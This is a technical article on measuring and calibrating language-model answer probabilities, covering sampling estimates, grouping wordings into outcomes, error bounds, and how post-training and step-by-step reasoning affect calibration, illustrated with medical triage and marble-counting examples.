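Someone without access to token probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set this out formally. Let $f$ be a function that is 1 if an answer expresses the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of the outcome is the average of $f$ over everything the model might write, and the share of $n$ sampled answers with $f=1$ estimates it. If the true probability is $p$ and the samples are independent, the standard error is

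$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gives an answer with probability 0.7, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of 0.065, so it will usually fall between 0.57 and 0.83. Two hundred samples reduce the standard error to 0.032, and about 2,100 are needed to reach 0.01. But counting requires no correction for tokenisation or length, since each answer counts once however the model spelled it.

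Direct sampling estimates rare outcomes poorly. If "intensive care" has a probability of 1%, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in any of 50 answers. The estimate is then zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it. Dorman and colleagues use the Wilson interval for direct sampling, which handles this case better. When an outcome doesn't appear in 50 samples, the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 7%.

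They also describe importance sampling, which can measure much rarer outcomes. It draws answers from an altered distribution $p^*$ in which the outcome is common, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each answer by $P(\text{answer})/p^*(\text{answer})$. To produce these answers, they repeatedly cut a text at some point and let the model rewrite the rest, accepting or rejecting each new version. They demonstrated the method on TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories that is small enough for them to generate millions of samples. A hospital that pays for each answer from a large model probably couldn't afford that many.

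Sampled frequencies match the model's probabilities only if the service samples at a temperature of 1 and doesn't drop unlikely tokens. Users are losing control over these settings too. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reports on his blog that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite still accept requests that include the old sampling settings but ignore them. Users of these models can measure how often the service gives an answer, but cannot tell whether that frequency matches the model's probability.

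When a model reasons before it answers, however, the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning written before it. Sampling the whole response repeatedly and counting the answers averages over the different lines of reasoning the model might have followed, which a single set of token probabilities can't do.

### Competition between wordings

A model can give an answer's meaning a high probability and still give each wording of it a low one, because the wordings split the total. Holtzman and colleagues named this surface-form competition in 2021. At the time, researchers often tested models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the full text of each option. If the right option was "whirlpool bath" but the model gave most of the probability to "bathtub", which was not an option, a wrong option could score highest.

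Their correction compares the probability of an answer after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt, which invites the same kind of answer without giving the question. The score is a form of pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid \text{question})}{P(a \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

A wording that is unusual everywhere gets credit for becoming more likely after this particular question. Applied to triage, with invented probabilities for the neutral prompt, the correction gives these ratios:

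| Answer | After the note | After a neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "immediate escalation" | 0.15 | 0.01 | 15 |
| "urgent review" | 0.45 | 0.09 | 5 |
| "routine follow-up" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The ratios can rank the answers, which is enough for a multiple-choice test. But they aren't probabilities, since they add up to 20.5. Rescaling them to add up to one doesn't help, because the two urgent answers would then total 0.98, whereas rescaling the original probabilities of the three phrases gives them a total of 0.71.

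The difference comes from what the division removes. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x)}$$

so the ratio expresses how strongly the evidence $x$ points to $a$ and leaves out how common $a$ was to begin with. "Routine follow-up" may have a high probability after a neutral prompt because it is a stock phrase, but also because most patients need nothing more. Dividing by that probability removes both effects, and the doctor needs the second one. Adding up the wordings of each outcome deals with the competition and keeps the base rate, at least to the extent that the model has learned it.

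Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, face a similar difficulty when they test whether models' predictions are logically consistent. A model divides its probability among competing continuations, so a valid continuation can have a very low probability. When a sentence says what a computer is not, the small model SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, because many other words would be just as true. To adjust for this, the researchers multiply the odds by an estimate of the number of plausible alternatives, about 53, and report a rescaled value of 0.58. (Their formula as printed gives about 0.23.) The rescaled value estimates whether "airplane" is an acceptable continuation. "Elephant" could be equally acceptable, so the values for different words don't have to add up to one and can't serve as probabilities of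 mutually exclusive outcomes.

### The outcome map

To add up wordings, one needs a rule that assigns each phrase to an outcome. An outcome map is such a rule, fixed before anyone looks at the test cases. Dixon calls it a semantic map. It sends every phrase $r$ either to one of the declared outcomes $y_1,\dots,y_K$ or to an extra category, "none of these", which takes refusals, irrelevant replies and anything too ambiguous to classify. Writing $\phi$ for the map, the grouped probability of outcome $k$ is

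$$q_k = \sum_{r:\,\phi(r)=y_k} P(r \mid x)$$

The sum $M = q_1 + \dots + q_K$ is the matched mass, and $1-M$ is the unmatched mass. Dividing by the matched mass gives probabilities that add up to one over the declared outcomes:

$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{M}$$

In Dixon's triage example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45, "immediate escalation" 0.15, "routine follow-up" 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10, and all other responses 0.05.

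| Outcome | Phrases | Grouped probability | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | "urgent review", "immediate escalation" | 0.60 | 0.632 |
| Routine | "routine follow-up" | 0.25 | 0.263 |
| Insufficient information | "insufficient information" | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| None of these | all other responses | 0.05 | — |

Grouping can make the result less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Dixon imagines a second prompt that gives the model the same facts in different words. "Urgent review" has a probability of 0.20 and "immediate escalation" has 0.40, so the most likely phrase has changed, but the total for urgent is still 0.60. A real change of prompt may also change the total. The 0.60 is not yet an estimate of the patient's risk. In Dixon's example, a correction fitted on known cases changes the grouped probabilities to 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01.

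Renormalising assumes that if the model had been made to choose a declared outcome whenever it said something else, those answers would have split in the same proportions as the rest. When only 0.05 of the probability is unmatched, the assumption hardly matters. The probability of urgent could be anywhere from 0.60, if none of the unmatched mass belongs there, to 0.65, if all of it does. But suppose the model usually refuses to give medical advice, so that "urgent" phrases have 0.12, "routine" phrases have 0.08 and refusals have 0.80. Renormalising gives urgent 0.60, but the possible range is 0.12 to 0.92. Anyone who reports the 0.60 should also report the matched mass, which is 0.20 here.

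Many published methods discard this information without mentioning it. The sepsis study by Gao and colleagues and the diabetes screening system *DIASENTINEL* both applied a softmax to the scores of two answer tokens. For tokens $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

because the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. This is the same as renormalising over two outcomes. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.0012 and "No" has 0.0008, the method gives "Yes" 0.60, even though the model was almost certain to begin its answer with some other token. Fine-tuning on the required format makes this less likely, but the two-token probability alone can't reveal whether it has happened.

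### Fixed maps and clusters of meaning

A triage answer has few sensible wordings, and somebody can list most of them. An open question such as "What is causing this patient's fever?" has too many possible answers to list. Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy for questions of this kind. The method samples several answers to one question and puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, which another language model usually judges. It then adds up the probability in each cluster, or counts its members, and calculates the entropy:

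$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and grows as they spread over more meanings. Without grouping, the five entries in Dixon's example have an entropy of 1.37. Grouping the two urgent phrases reduces it to 1.03, and the difference of 0.34 was only uncertainty about wording. People use semantic entropy to detect answers that a model may have made up, since made-up answers often differ each time the model is asked.

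Entropy is much less useful as an event probability, because it doesn't show which outcome is likely. A model that gives urgent 0.9 and routine 0.1 has the same entropy as one that gives urgent 0.1 and routine 0.9. The cluster probabilities contain more information, but the clusters are different for every question and cover only the meanings in the sampled answers. If no sampled answer mentions intensive care, there is no cluster for it. Checking calibration for an outcome requires following it across many patients, so its definition has to be the same for all of them.

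A fixed map provides that definition, but its author may overlook some wordings. To combine the two methods, a developer could sample answers on some preliminary cases, cluster them to find out how the model expresses each outcome, and use the clusters to write the map. For free text, the map can be a trained classifier instead of a list of phrases, as long as nobody changes it afterwards. In Dixon's procedure, researchers may try out phrases and groupings on one set of cases, but they freeze them before opening the final test set so that they can't adjust the map to get the results they want.

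### Phrases that do not fit, and maps that disagree

Wagner and Abend ask what a map should do with a phrase like "probably heads". For example, a model might give "heads" a probability of 0.10, "probably heads" 0.60, "tails" 0.20 and everything else 0.10. The map could reasonably treat the hedged phrase in at least three ways.

- **Count it as heads.** Heads then has 0.70 out of a matched mass of 0.90, which gives 0.78.
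- **Count it as none of these**, because it doesn't say how the coin landed. Heads has 0.10 out of 0.30, which gives 0.33.
- **Split it.** If "probably" means 70%, then 0.42 of its probability goes to heads and 0.18 to tails. Heads has 0.52 out of 0.90, which gives 0.58.

The same phrase probabilities therefore make heads likely, unlikely or slightly better than even, depending on how phrases are mapped to outcomes. Splitting the hedged phrase's probability between heads and tails seems closest to what a writer would mean, but it requires a number for "probably", and people differ about that number. It also treats the phrase as a stated probability instead of a report of an event, so the total mixes two kinds of evidence. Changing the prompt is often better than refining the mapping. If the prompt allows only "heads" or "tails", the hedged phrase should mostly disappear, although the model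 may then choose the more likely side every time.

Other answers are difficult to map to an outcome for different reasons. "Urgent review if the fever returns" depends on something that hasn't happened yet. "Urgent review is not necessary" names one outcome but means another, so a map that searches for keywords will misclassify it. Longer answers may describe several events at once, which Wagner and Abend give as another reason the mapping is hard to extend beyond simple cases.

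Even without hedges or conditions, the declared list leaves room for choice. In the triage example, Dixon treats "insufficient information" as an outcome alongside urgent and routine, although the phrase describes the note rather than the patient's condition. A hospital that wanted probabilities only for the patient's condition could reasonably map the phrase to "none of these". The matched mass would fall to 0.85, and the probability of urgent would rise from 0.632 to 0.60/0.85 = 0.706. Another hospital might require that any patient with an unclear note be seen at once. It would map the phrase to urgent, which gives a probability of 0.70/0.95 = 0.737.

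Dixon proves that the renormalised probabilities are unique once the model, the prompt and the map are fixed, provided the map matches some of the probability mass. The proof doesn't determine which map to choose, and Dixon notes that two defensible groupings can produce different probabilities from the same language distribution. The map must therefore be fixed before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, a researcher could make a poor method look well calibrated by picking among 0.632, 0.706 and 0.737 after learning how many patients were urgent.

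Better grouping also can't make a phrase refer to the declared outcome. "Urgent review" recommends an action, while the outcome the doctor can check is whether the patient moves to intensive care or dies within 24 hours. Some patients need an urgent review because it will prevent that outcome. Asking the model directly about the outcome at least produces phrases that refer to it.

### How much a grouping error can matter

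Once somebody has chosen a map, they can still carry it out imperfectly. The list of phrases may leave out some wordings or put others under the wrong outcome, and the phrase probabilities may themselves be inaccurate. Dixon derives a limit on the combined effect. Let $e_{\text{sem}}$ be the total probability of the phrases that the list omits or wrongly includes, added up over the outcomes, and let $e_{\text{score}}$ be the total error in the probabilities of the groups that were scored. Write $e$ for their sum and $m_0$ for the least matched mass that the correct grouping could have. If $e < m_0$, then the calculated probabilities $\tilde p_k$ and the correct ones $p_k$ satisfy

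$$\sum_k |\tilde p_k - p_k| \leq \frac{2e}{m_0}$$

Before renormalising, the grouped probabilities are wrong by at most $e$ in total. The matched mass is their sum, so it is also wrong by at most $e$. Dividing by a matched mass of at least $m_0$ makes each error at most $e/m_0$, and adding the two gives the bound.

If the grouping error is 0.02 and the scoring error is 0.01, then $e = 0.03$. The bound is 0.075 if at least 0.8 of the probability is matched, but 0.30 if the matched mass could be as low as 0.2. These bounds apply to the error summed over all outcomes. Since the probabilities add up to one, the other outcomes must lose whatever one outcome gains, so a single outcome can be wrong by at most half the bound, which is 0.0375 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. A phrase placed under the wrong outcome counts twice in $e$, because one group lacks it and another wrongly contains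 it.

The total error is usually smaller than the bound, but it can equal the bound when an outcome is rare. Suppose the matched mass is 0.8 and the phrases for intensive care have a total probability of 0.03. If the list contains none of them, the calculation gives intensive care a probability of zero instead of the correct 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375. The other outcomes together gain the same amount, so the total error is exactly 0.075. That looks small, even though the calculation has ruled out the outcome that worries the doctor most.

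Using the bound requires knowing how large the errors are. Scoring errors are fairly easy to check. In Dixon's controlled experiment, two ways of calculating the probabilities agreed at the precision reported. Grouping errors are harder to find because rerunning the calculation with the same list repeats the mistake. Dixon suggests independent reviews of the phrases or comparisons with alternative maps chosen in advance. The bound also doesn't cover disagreement about the map itself. The hospitals that got 0.632 and 0.706 from the same answers could both have grouped every phrase as their maps required, with $e = 0$. Only the patients' actual outcomes could show whether either number was close to the risk.

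## When a base model's answers are calibrated, and what post-training and reasoning change

With an answer key, researchers can check grouped probabilities on thousands of questions without waiting for patients' outcomes. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Base models that answered immediately were usually calibrated, but post-trained models often were not, and neither were models that reasoned step by step about mathematics. They also propose a theory of why a model that has only learned to predict tokens should be calibrated about what its answers mean.

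### Calibration of grouped answers

Nakkiran and colleagues use an outcome map, which they call a collapsing function, to group different wordings of the same answer. The answer with the largest total probability is the model's prediction, and that total, $v$, is its confidence. They test top-label calibration, which doesn't restrict how the model divides the remaining $1-v$ among the other answers. The result also depends on the map, so the same model might be calibrated when the map groups answers by length but miscalibrated when it groups them by meaning.

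### Why miscalibration raises the log loss

Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. We can correct this by multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by 9/14 and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. The top answer's total falls from 0.70 to 0.45 while the other answers keep their 0.30, and rescaling turns these into 0.60 and 0.40. The average log loss on these questions falls by 0.023.

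More generally, let $a$ be the share of correct predictions among questions with confidence $v$, and multiply the top answer's wordings by $e^\tau$. After rescaling, the average log loss has changed by

$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln(1 - v + v e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

The curve is convex and has slope $v - a$ at $\tau = 0$, so no value of $\tau$ lowers the loss if confidence equals accuracy, but a small step in the right direction does if they differ. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for every map and set of questions, a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers if and only if no reweighting of this kind, with $\tau$ depending only on the confidence, would reduce its log loss.

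They also prove a version for models that are only roughly calibrated. For log loss, it implies that if confidence exceeds accuracy by $g$ on every question, reweighting can reduce the loss by at least $2g^2$ per question. For a gap of 0.1, the reduction is at least 0.02. But lowering a confidence of 0.70 to match an accuracy of 0.68 reduces the loss by less than 0.001, so training puts very little pressure on a model to remove small calibration errors.

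The equivalence doesn't show that any real model is calibrated, because training may not have made every useful reweighting. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training a base model makes all the reweightings that are easy for the model to learn. Earlier theory only partly supports this assumption. It shows that if small networks can express a set of corrections, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves none of those corrections to be made, but real training may not reach that minimum.

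The assumption is more plausible for language models than for many other networks. Developers of language models watch the loss on text outside the training data and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often continue past that point because accuracy is still improving, and Nakkiran and colleagues suggest this is why some classifiers are severely overconfident.

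### What the model must know before it writes

The correction changes the probabilities of whole answers, but a model produces one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it must change the probability of its first token, and the right change depends on where that token is likely to lead. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the top group, given the tokens so far. Each possible next token then has its probability multiplied by

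$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

before rescaling. In this invented example, "Paris" has a total probability of 0.7 and the correction should reduce it to 0.6:

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending at "Paris" | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
| "Rome" | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.133 |

The model needs the chances in the third column before it writes anything. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these chances were available inside the network, a small additional calculation could make the correction. The correction is therefore easy to express, but the claim that it is also easy to learn is still a conjecture.

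These steps lead to a prediction, which the paper calls heuristic, that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of its own final answers. For example, a model that outputs "Paris" 60% of the time and "Rome" 40% of the time only has to predict that split, not identify the correct answer. Researchers can therefore test this condition without an answer key.

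The argument doesn't extend to full calibration, where the correction could depend on the whole distribution over answers. Nakkiran and colleagues think there are too many such corrections for training to learn them all from limited data. The theory therefore gives a doctor no assurance that the probability a model assigns to a patient's third most likely outcome is calibrated.

### The experiments

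Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of questions:

- **GSM8K**, school arithmetic problems
- **OpenMathInstruct-2**, mostly competition-style mathematics
- **TriviaQA**, general trivia
- **SimpleQA**, factual questions selected because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o found them hard

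Each prompt contained five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, with a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, using text rules for most of the mathematics and another language model for the rest. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE.

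Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. According to the theory, the choice between these styles shouldn't affect calibration, because a model can predict the meaning of its answer before generating the wording. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Small models make more mistakes, but they can still be calibrated if their confidence is correspondingly low.

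Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To find out which kind of post-training was responsible, the researchers compared three models from one lineage. The first was the base model Mistral-7B, and the second was a version of Zephyr that had also learned from example answers. The third had then gone through direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the one that a judge preferred. This third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the first two were better calibrated.

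This fits the theory, because training on example answers still minimises log loss, whereas preference training does not. The evidence comes from only one lineage, though, and most published post-trained models have gone through several stages that outsiders can't separate. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to reinforcement learning in their 2025 preprint, but to instruction-tuning procedures more generally in the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

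They tested the self-prediction condition with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network unchanged. They trained LoRA versions of five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K to immediately give the final answers the original models would have reached in each of the three styles. The training data contained 50 sampled answers per question, whether right or wrong. They then measured how much the new model's log loss exceeded the lowest possible value, which isn't zero because the original model's answers vary.

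Of the 15 combinations of model and style, the ones with a small excess were well calibrated. The large excesses and large calibration errors came from step-by-step reasoning, and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The smallest model's case is informative because it had trouble predicting its own answers and was miscalibrated without reasoning step by step. But 15 combinations from one model family on one set of questions can't establish that poor self-prediction causes miscalibration.

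### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. This result follows from how Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration. They compared the share of a model's attempts that gave the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. Suppose that on every question, 60% of a model's attempts reach the right answer, and the other 40% make different mistakes that lead to many different wrong answers. The most common answer is then always right, so the model's accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 60%.

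The model's log loss would be lower if it put more probability on its most common answer. To do that, it would have to steer towards that answer from the first words of its reasoning, before working out the answer, and reasoning is useful because the model can't do this.

In the example, 0.6 is still the correct probability that a single response is right, but it is too low as the probability that the most common answer among 50 responses is right.

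Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. Shifting every confidence by the same amount would therefore worsen calibration on one of the two datasets.

### Questions like those in the training data

The theory compares calibration and log loss on the same set of questions and answers. Base models aren't trained only on TriviaQA or GSM8K, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text is broad enough for a model to behave as though it had been trained on each set. They expect this assumption to fail for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the answer people usually give to these questions is often wrong.

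Suppose a model reads patient notes from a hospital ward and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the patient will deteriorate, though only 40% of such patients do. Lowering that probability would reduce the log loss on the ward's records. But if those records were never in the training text, the correction would not have reduced the training loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect the model to have learned it.

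The experiments show that, on material resembling their training data, base models can be calibrated about whether they have correctly answered questions with known answers. The experiments didn't test forecasts or local risks. For future events, the training text contains only people's guesses, as with the unseen coin toss.

### Why reward training concentrates probability

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and developers adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose answer A has a 0.6 chance of being correct and answer B has a 0.4 chance. Sampling the answers in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while always answering A is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours giving A a probability of 1.

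As Wagner and Abend point out, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Let $p(y)$ be the original probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ its new probability, $r(y)$ its expected reward and $b$ the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - b\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

At the best $\pi$, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, which requires $r(y) - b\ln(\pi(y)/p(y))$ to be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

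$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

In the example, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With $b = 0.1$, the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2}$, or about 11, and the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.92. The table shows the same calculation for other starting probabilities, with two answers and a reward of 1 for a correct one.

| Before reward training | After, with $b = 0.5$ | After, with $b = 0.1$ |
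|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.992 |
| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.9994 |

The probabilities keep their order, so in this ideal case someone who knew $b$ could recover the original values. With a weak penalty, however, starting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 both end up above 0.99. Real training also departs from the ideal case because it stops before reaching the optimum. If human raters supply the reward, $r(y)$ measures what they like, and probability can concentrate on a wrong answer that they favor.

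Wagner and Abend argue that calibration is the wrong goal for a model that generates answers. Their argument is a fair defence of a model trained in this way, but it also means a doctor shouldn't read the 0.92 as the probability that the answer is right.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared training on examples with reward training, using three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used 500 training questions for each task and took the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence. They also left out the penalty, which they describe as common practice, so $b$ was zero and nothing in the objective favoured the original probabilities. These are the results for the largest model on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

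| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| After training on examples | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| After reward training | 83.8% | 0.148 |

Reward training slightly improved the ECE, mostly because the model made fewer mistakes. Its confidence was still close to 1 on most questions. Yaldiz and colleagues call the starting models "base", but Nakkiran and colleagues list the same Qwen3 releases as instruction-tuned. The starting models' extreme confidence suggests that earlier post-training had already harmed their calibration. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because only the reward-trained models reasoned before answering.

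*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed models during reward training on problems with checkable answers and found that their confidence rose and their overconfidence got worse. Even the models it describes as base had an expected calibration error above 0.3 on mathematical reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness doesn't produce calibration and that developers have to train for it separately.

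### The answer token after a chain of reasoning

Suppose a model reasons about a nurse's note before answering "urgent" or "routine". In 70% of its attempts the reasoning concludes that the case is urgent, and in 30% that it is routine. After either conclusion, the model gives the matching word a probability of 0.99. The probability of "urgent" over all possible chains of reasoning $c$ is

$$P(\text{urgent} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(\text{urgent} \mid x, c)$$

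which comes to 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. But anyone who looks at the answer token in one response will see either "urgent" at 0.99 or "routine" at 0.99. The uncertainty lies almost entirely in which chain the model writes, and the token probability comes after that choice.

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from their starting models, on CommonsenseQA and on a content-moderation task. The models gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and task, whether the answer was right or wrong. They argue that reward training can't improve calibration by selecting among these responses, because hardly any express moderate confidence.

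When the model's reasoning was then replaced with reasoning from a different question that had led to a different answer, the model switched to the answer supported by the new reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, and still gave it a probability close to 1. The final token thus reflects the conclusion of the preceding reasoning, even when that reasoning is about another question.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model answered that something 2 inches long was 3 inches long. The probability it gave the wrong answer rose sharply as its reasoning approached that conclusion, and ended higher than when it answered without reasoning. Longer chains of reasoning tended to come with lower confidence on average, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

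Welch and colleagues mainly studied discrimination, or how well a confidence measure separates right answers from wrong ones. Without reasoning, answer-token probabilities were often the best measure they tried. When the models reasoned, these probabilities discriminated less well, even where accuracy improved. The effect was larger in a version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason than in one only prompted to reason. Poor discrimination is more serious than inflated probabilities, because a correction that keeps their order can't improve the ranking.

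### Measurements on recent reasoning models

Not every reasoning model behaves this way. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended OpenAI's GPT-4 test to up to 20 open-weight models, comparing the probabilities that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions gave to answer letters. Instruction tuning usually made calibration worse, and many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Mistral's models were an exception. Preference training did harm a Mistral model's calibration in the earlier comparison, so that harm probably depends on the training recipe as well as the underlying network.

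Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to an option early and gave that option's letter nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options at length, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. These two models were calibrated about as well as the base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but the developers haven't published enough detail for them to check.

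The Qwen3 finding conflicts with Yaldiz and colleagues' result that almost all answer tokens had probabilities above 0.99. The two groups used different questions, prompts and model versions. Müller and colleagues also restricted the output to the answer letters and included GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions for which high probabilities are less justified. Neither study shows which difference explains the conflict, so a developer can't assume that a result for one Qwen3 setup will hold for another.

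Having the base model supply the probability of a reasoning model's answer doesn't solve the problem either. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this with five pairs of Qwen3 models, both with and without the reasoning included. The base models' probabilities were a worse guide to correctness than agreement among several answers from the reasoning model. A likely reason is that long chains of reasoning differ too much from the text the base model learned to predict.

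Agreement among samples was also reliable in the other studies. Welch and colleagues took ten responses per question and found that the share supporting the most common answer remained a reliable guide when models reasoned. Müller and colleagues used ten responses per prompt, in a set of 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. They describe agreement as well calibrated, and found it the only reliable method of the four they used for long answers.

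Their main comparison, however, uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. Suppose answers with confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The correlation is 1, although every confidence is too low. Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' findings, but those findings included clear miscalibration when post-trained models reasoned about mathematics. It is safer to conclude that agreement usually identifies which answers are more likely to be right, but that its numerical value still needs checking for each model and task.

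All these measurements come from open-weight models, mostly released in 2025 or earlier. Outsiders can't repeat the answer-token tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't return log probabilities, but they can sample its answers and measure how often they agree.

A model can also make the same mistake in all ten attempts, which gives a wrong answer a confidence of 1. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that this was systematic on their test questions, which contain the information needed to answer them. But if a nurse's note leaves out a blood test that would have changed the answer, ten attempts to assess the patient from that note can all agree on "routine".

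## Outcomes whose odds are given in the prompt

Tests with marbles, dice and coins give the model all the facts it needs in the prompt, whereas a model that misjudges a patient's risk may lack relevant facts. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones and somebody picks one without looking, the probability of red is 99/197, or 0.503. Researchers can calculate this from the counts, so they don't need an answer key or a record of what happened next.

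Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave GPT-4o this problem, and the model assigned "red" a probability of 99.7%. The softmax would have produced the correct probabilities if the score for "red" had exceeded the score for "blue" by ln(99/98), or about 0.01, but 99.7% implies a gap of about 5.8. As a forecast of the draw, 99.7% has an expected log loss of 2.89, compared with 0.69 for the correct probability.

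### Three sets of problems

Lovering and colleagues wrote 165,000 problems about the colours of marbles, shirts and cans of paint. They wrote another 33,600 word problems. In one of these, lightning strikes a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, and the model has to name the tree's species. In a third set of 4,500 problems, somebody draws a whole number at random from a short interval. They tested four OpenAI models, and both base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open-weight models.

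They used three measures. The first is the total probability of the valid options, which is the matched mass, with different capitals and leading spaces counted together. The second is the distance between the model's probabilities $\pi_i$ and the correct ones $p_i$. They call it the Wasserstein distance, and in their worked examples it equals

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (\pi_i - p_i)^2}$$

When two options share all the probability, $d$ is about 1.4 times the error in either one. The third measure, which the paper calls relative entropy, is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the correct ones. A negative value means the model's probabilities are too concentrated.

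These are the distances for some of the instruction-tuned models and for simple rules that need no model:

| | Colours | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the larger group 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Always give the larger group 1 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
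| Always give the first option 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o's score on colours corresponds to an average error of about 28 percentage points. The rule that gives the larger group a probability of 0.7, whatever the counts, has an average error of about 11 points and beat every model on both sets. Random probabilities also beat the models, partly because the method of generating them kept both options between 0.27 and 0.73. The GPT models' scores on word problems understate how well they chose between the options. Some of these models put as little as 46% of their probability on the valid options, and the distance counts the missing probability as error.

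The same complication affects the comparison with base models. On colours, base models gave the valid options only 30% to 54% of the probability, because a sentence about a marble can continue in many ways. If the bag holds 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of the other, a model that splits 38% of the probability between the two colours in the correct proportion still has a distance of 0.46 from the correct probabilities.

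The number problems allow a fairer comparison because the base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers. The base models' distances were between 0.13 and 0.21, and those of their instruction-tuned versions were between 0.22 and 0.71. The most likely number had an average probability of 28% in the base models and 66% in the tuned ones, compared with the correct figure of 23%. The tuned models did worse even though only they had instructions to match the odds.

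### The first option, the second or the larger

The models' probabilities depended on which colours the problem used and which came first, as well as on the counts, so they couldn't be corrected using the counts alone. With 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, GPT-4o gave white a probability of 0.755, when the correct value was 0.658. With the colours swapped, it gave purple 0.905, though the correct value was the same.

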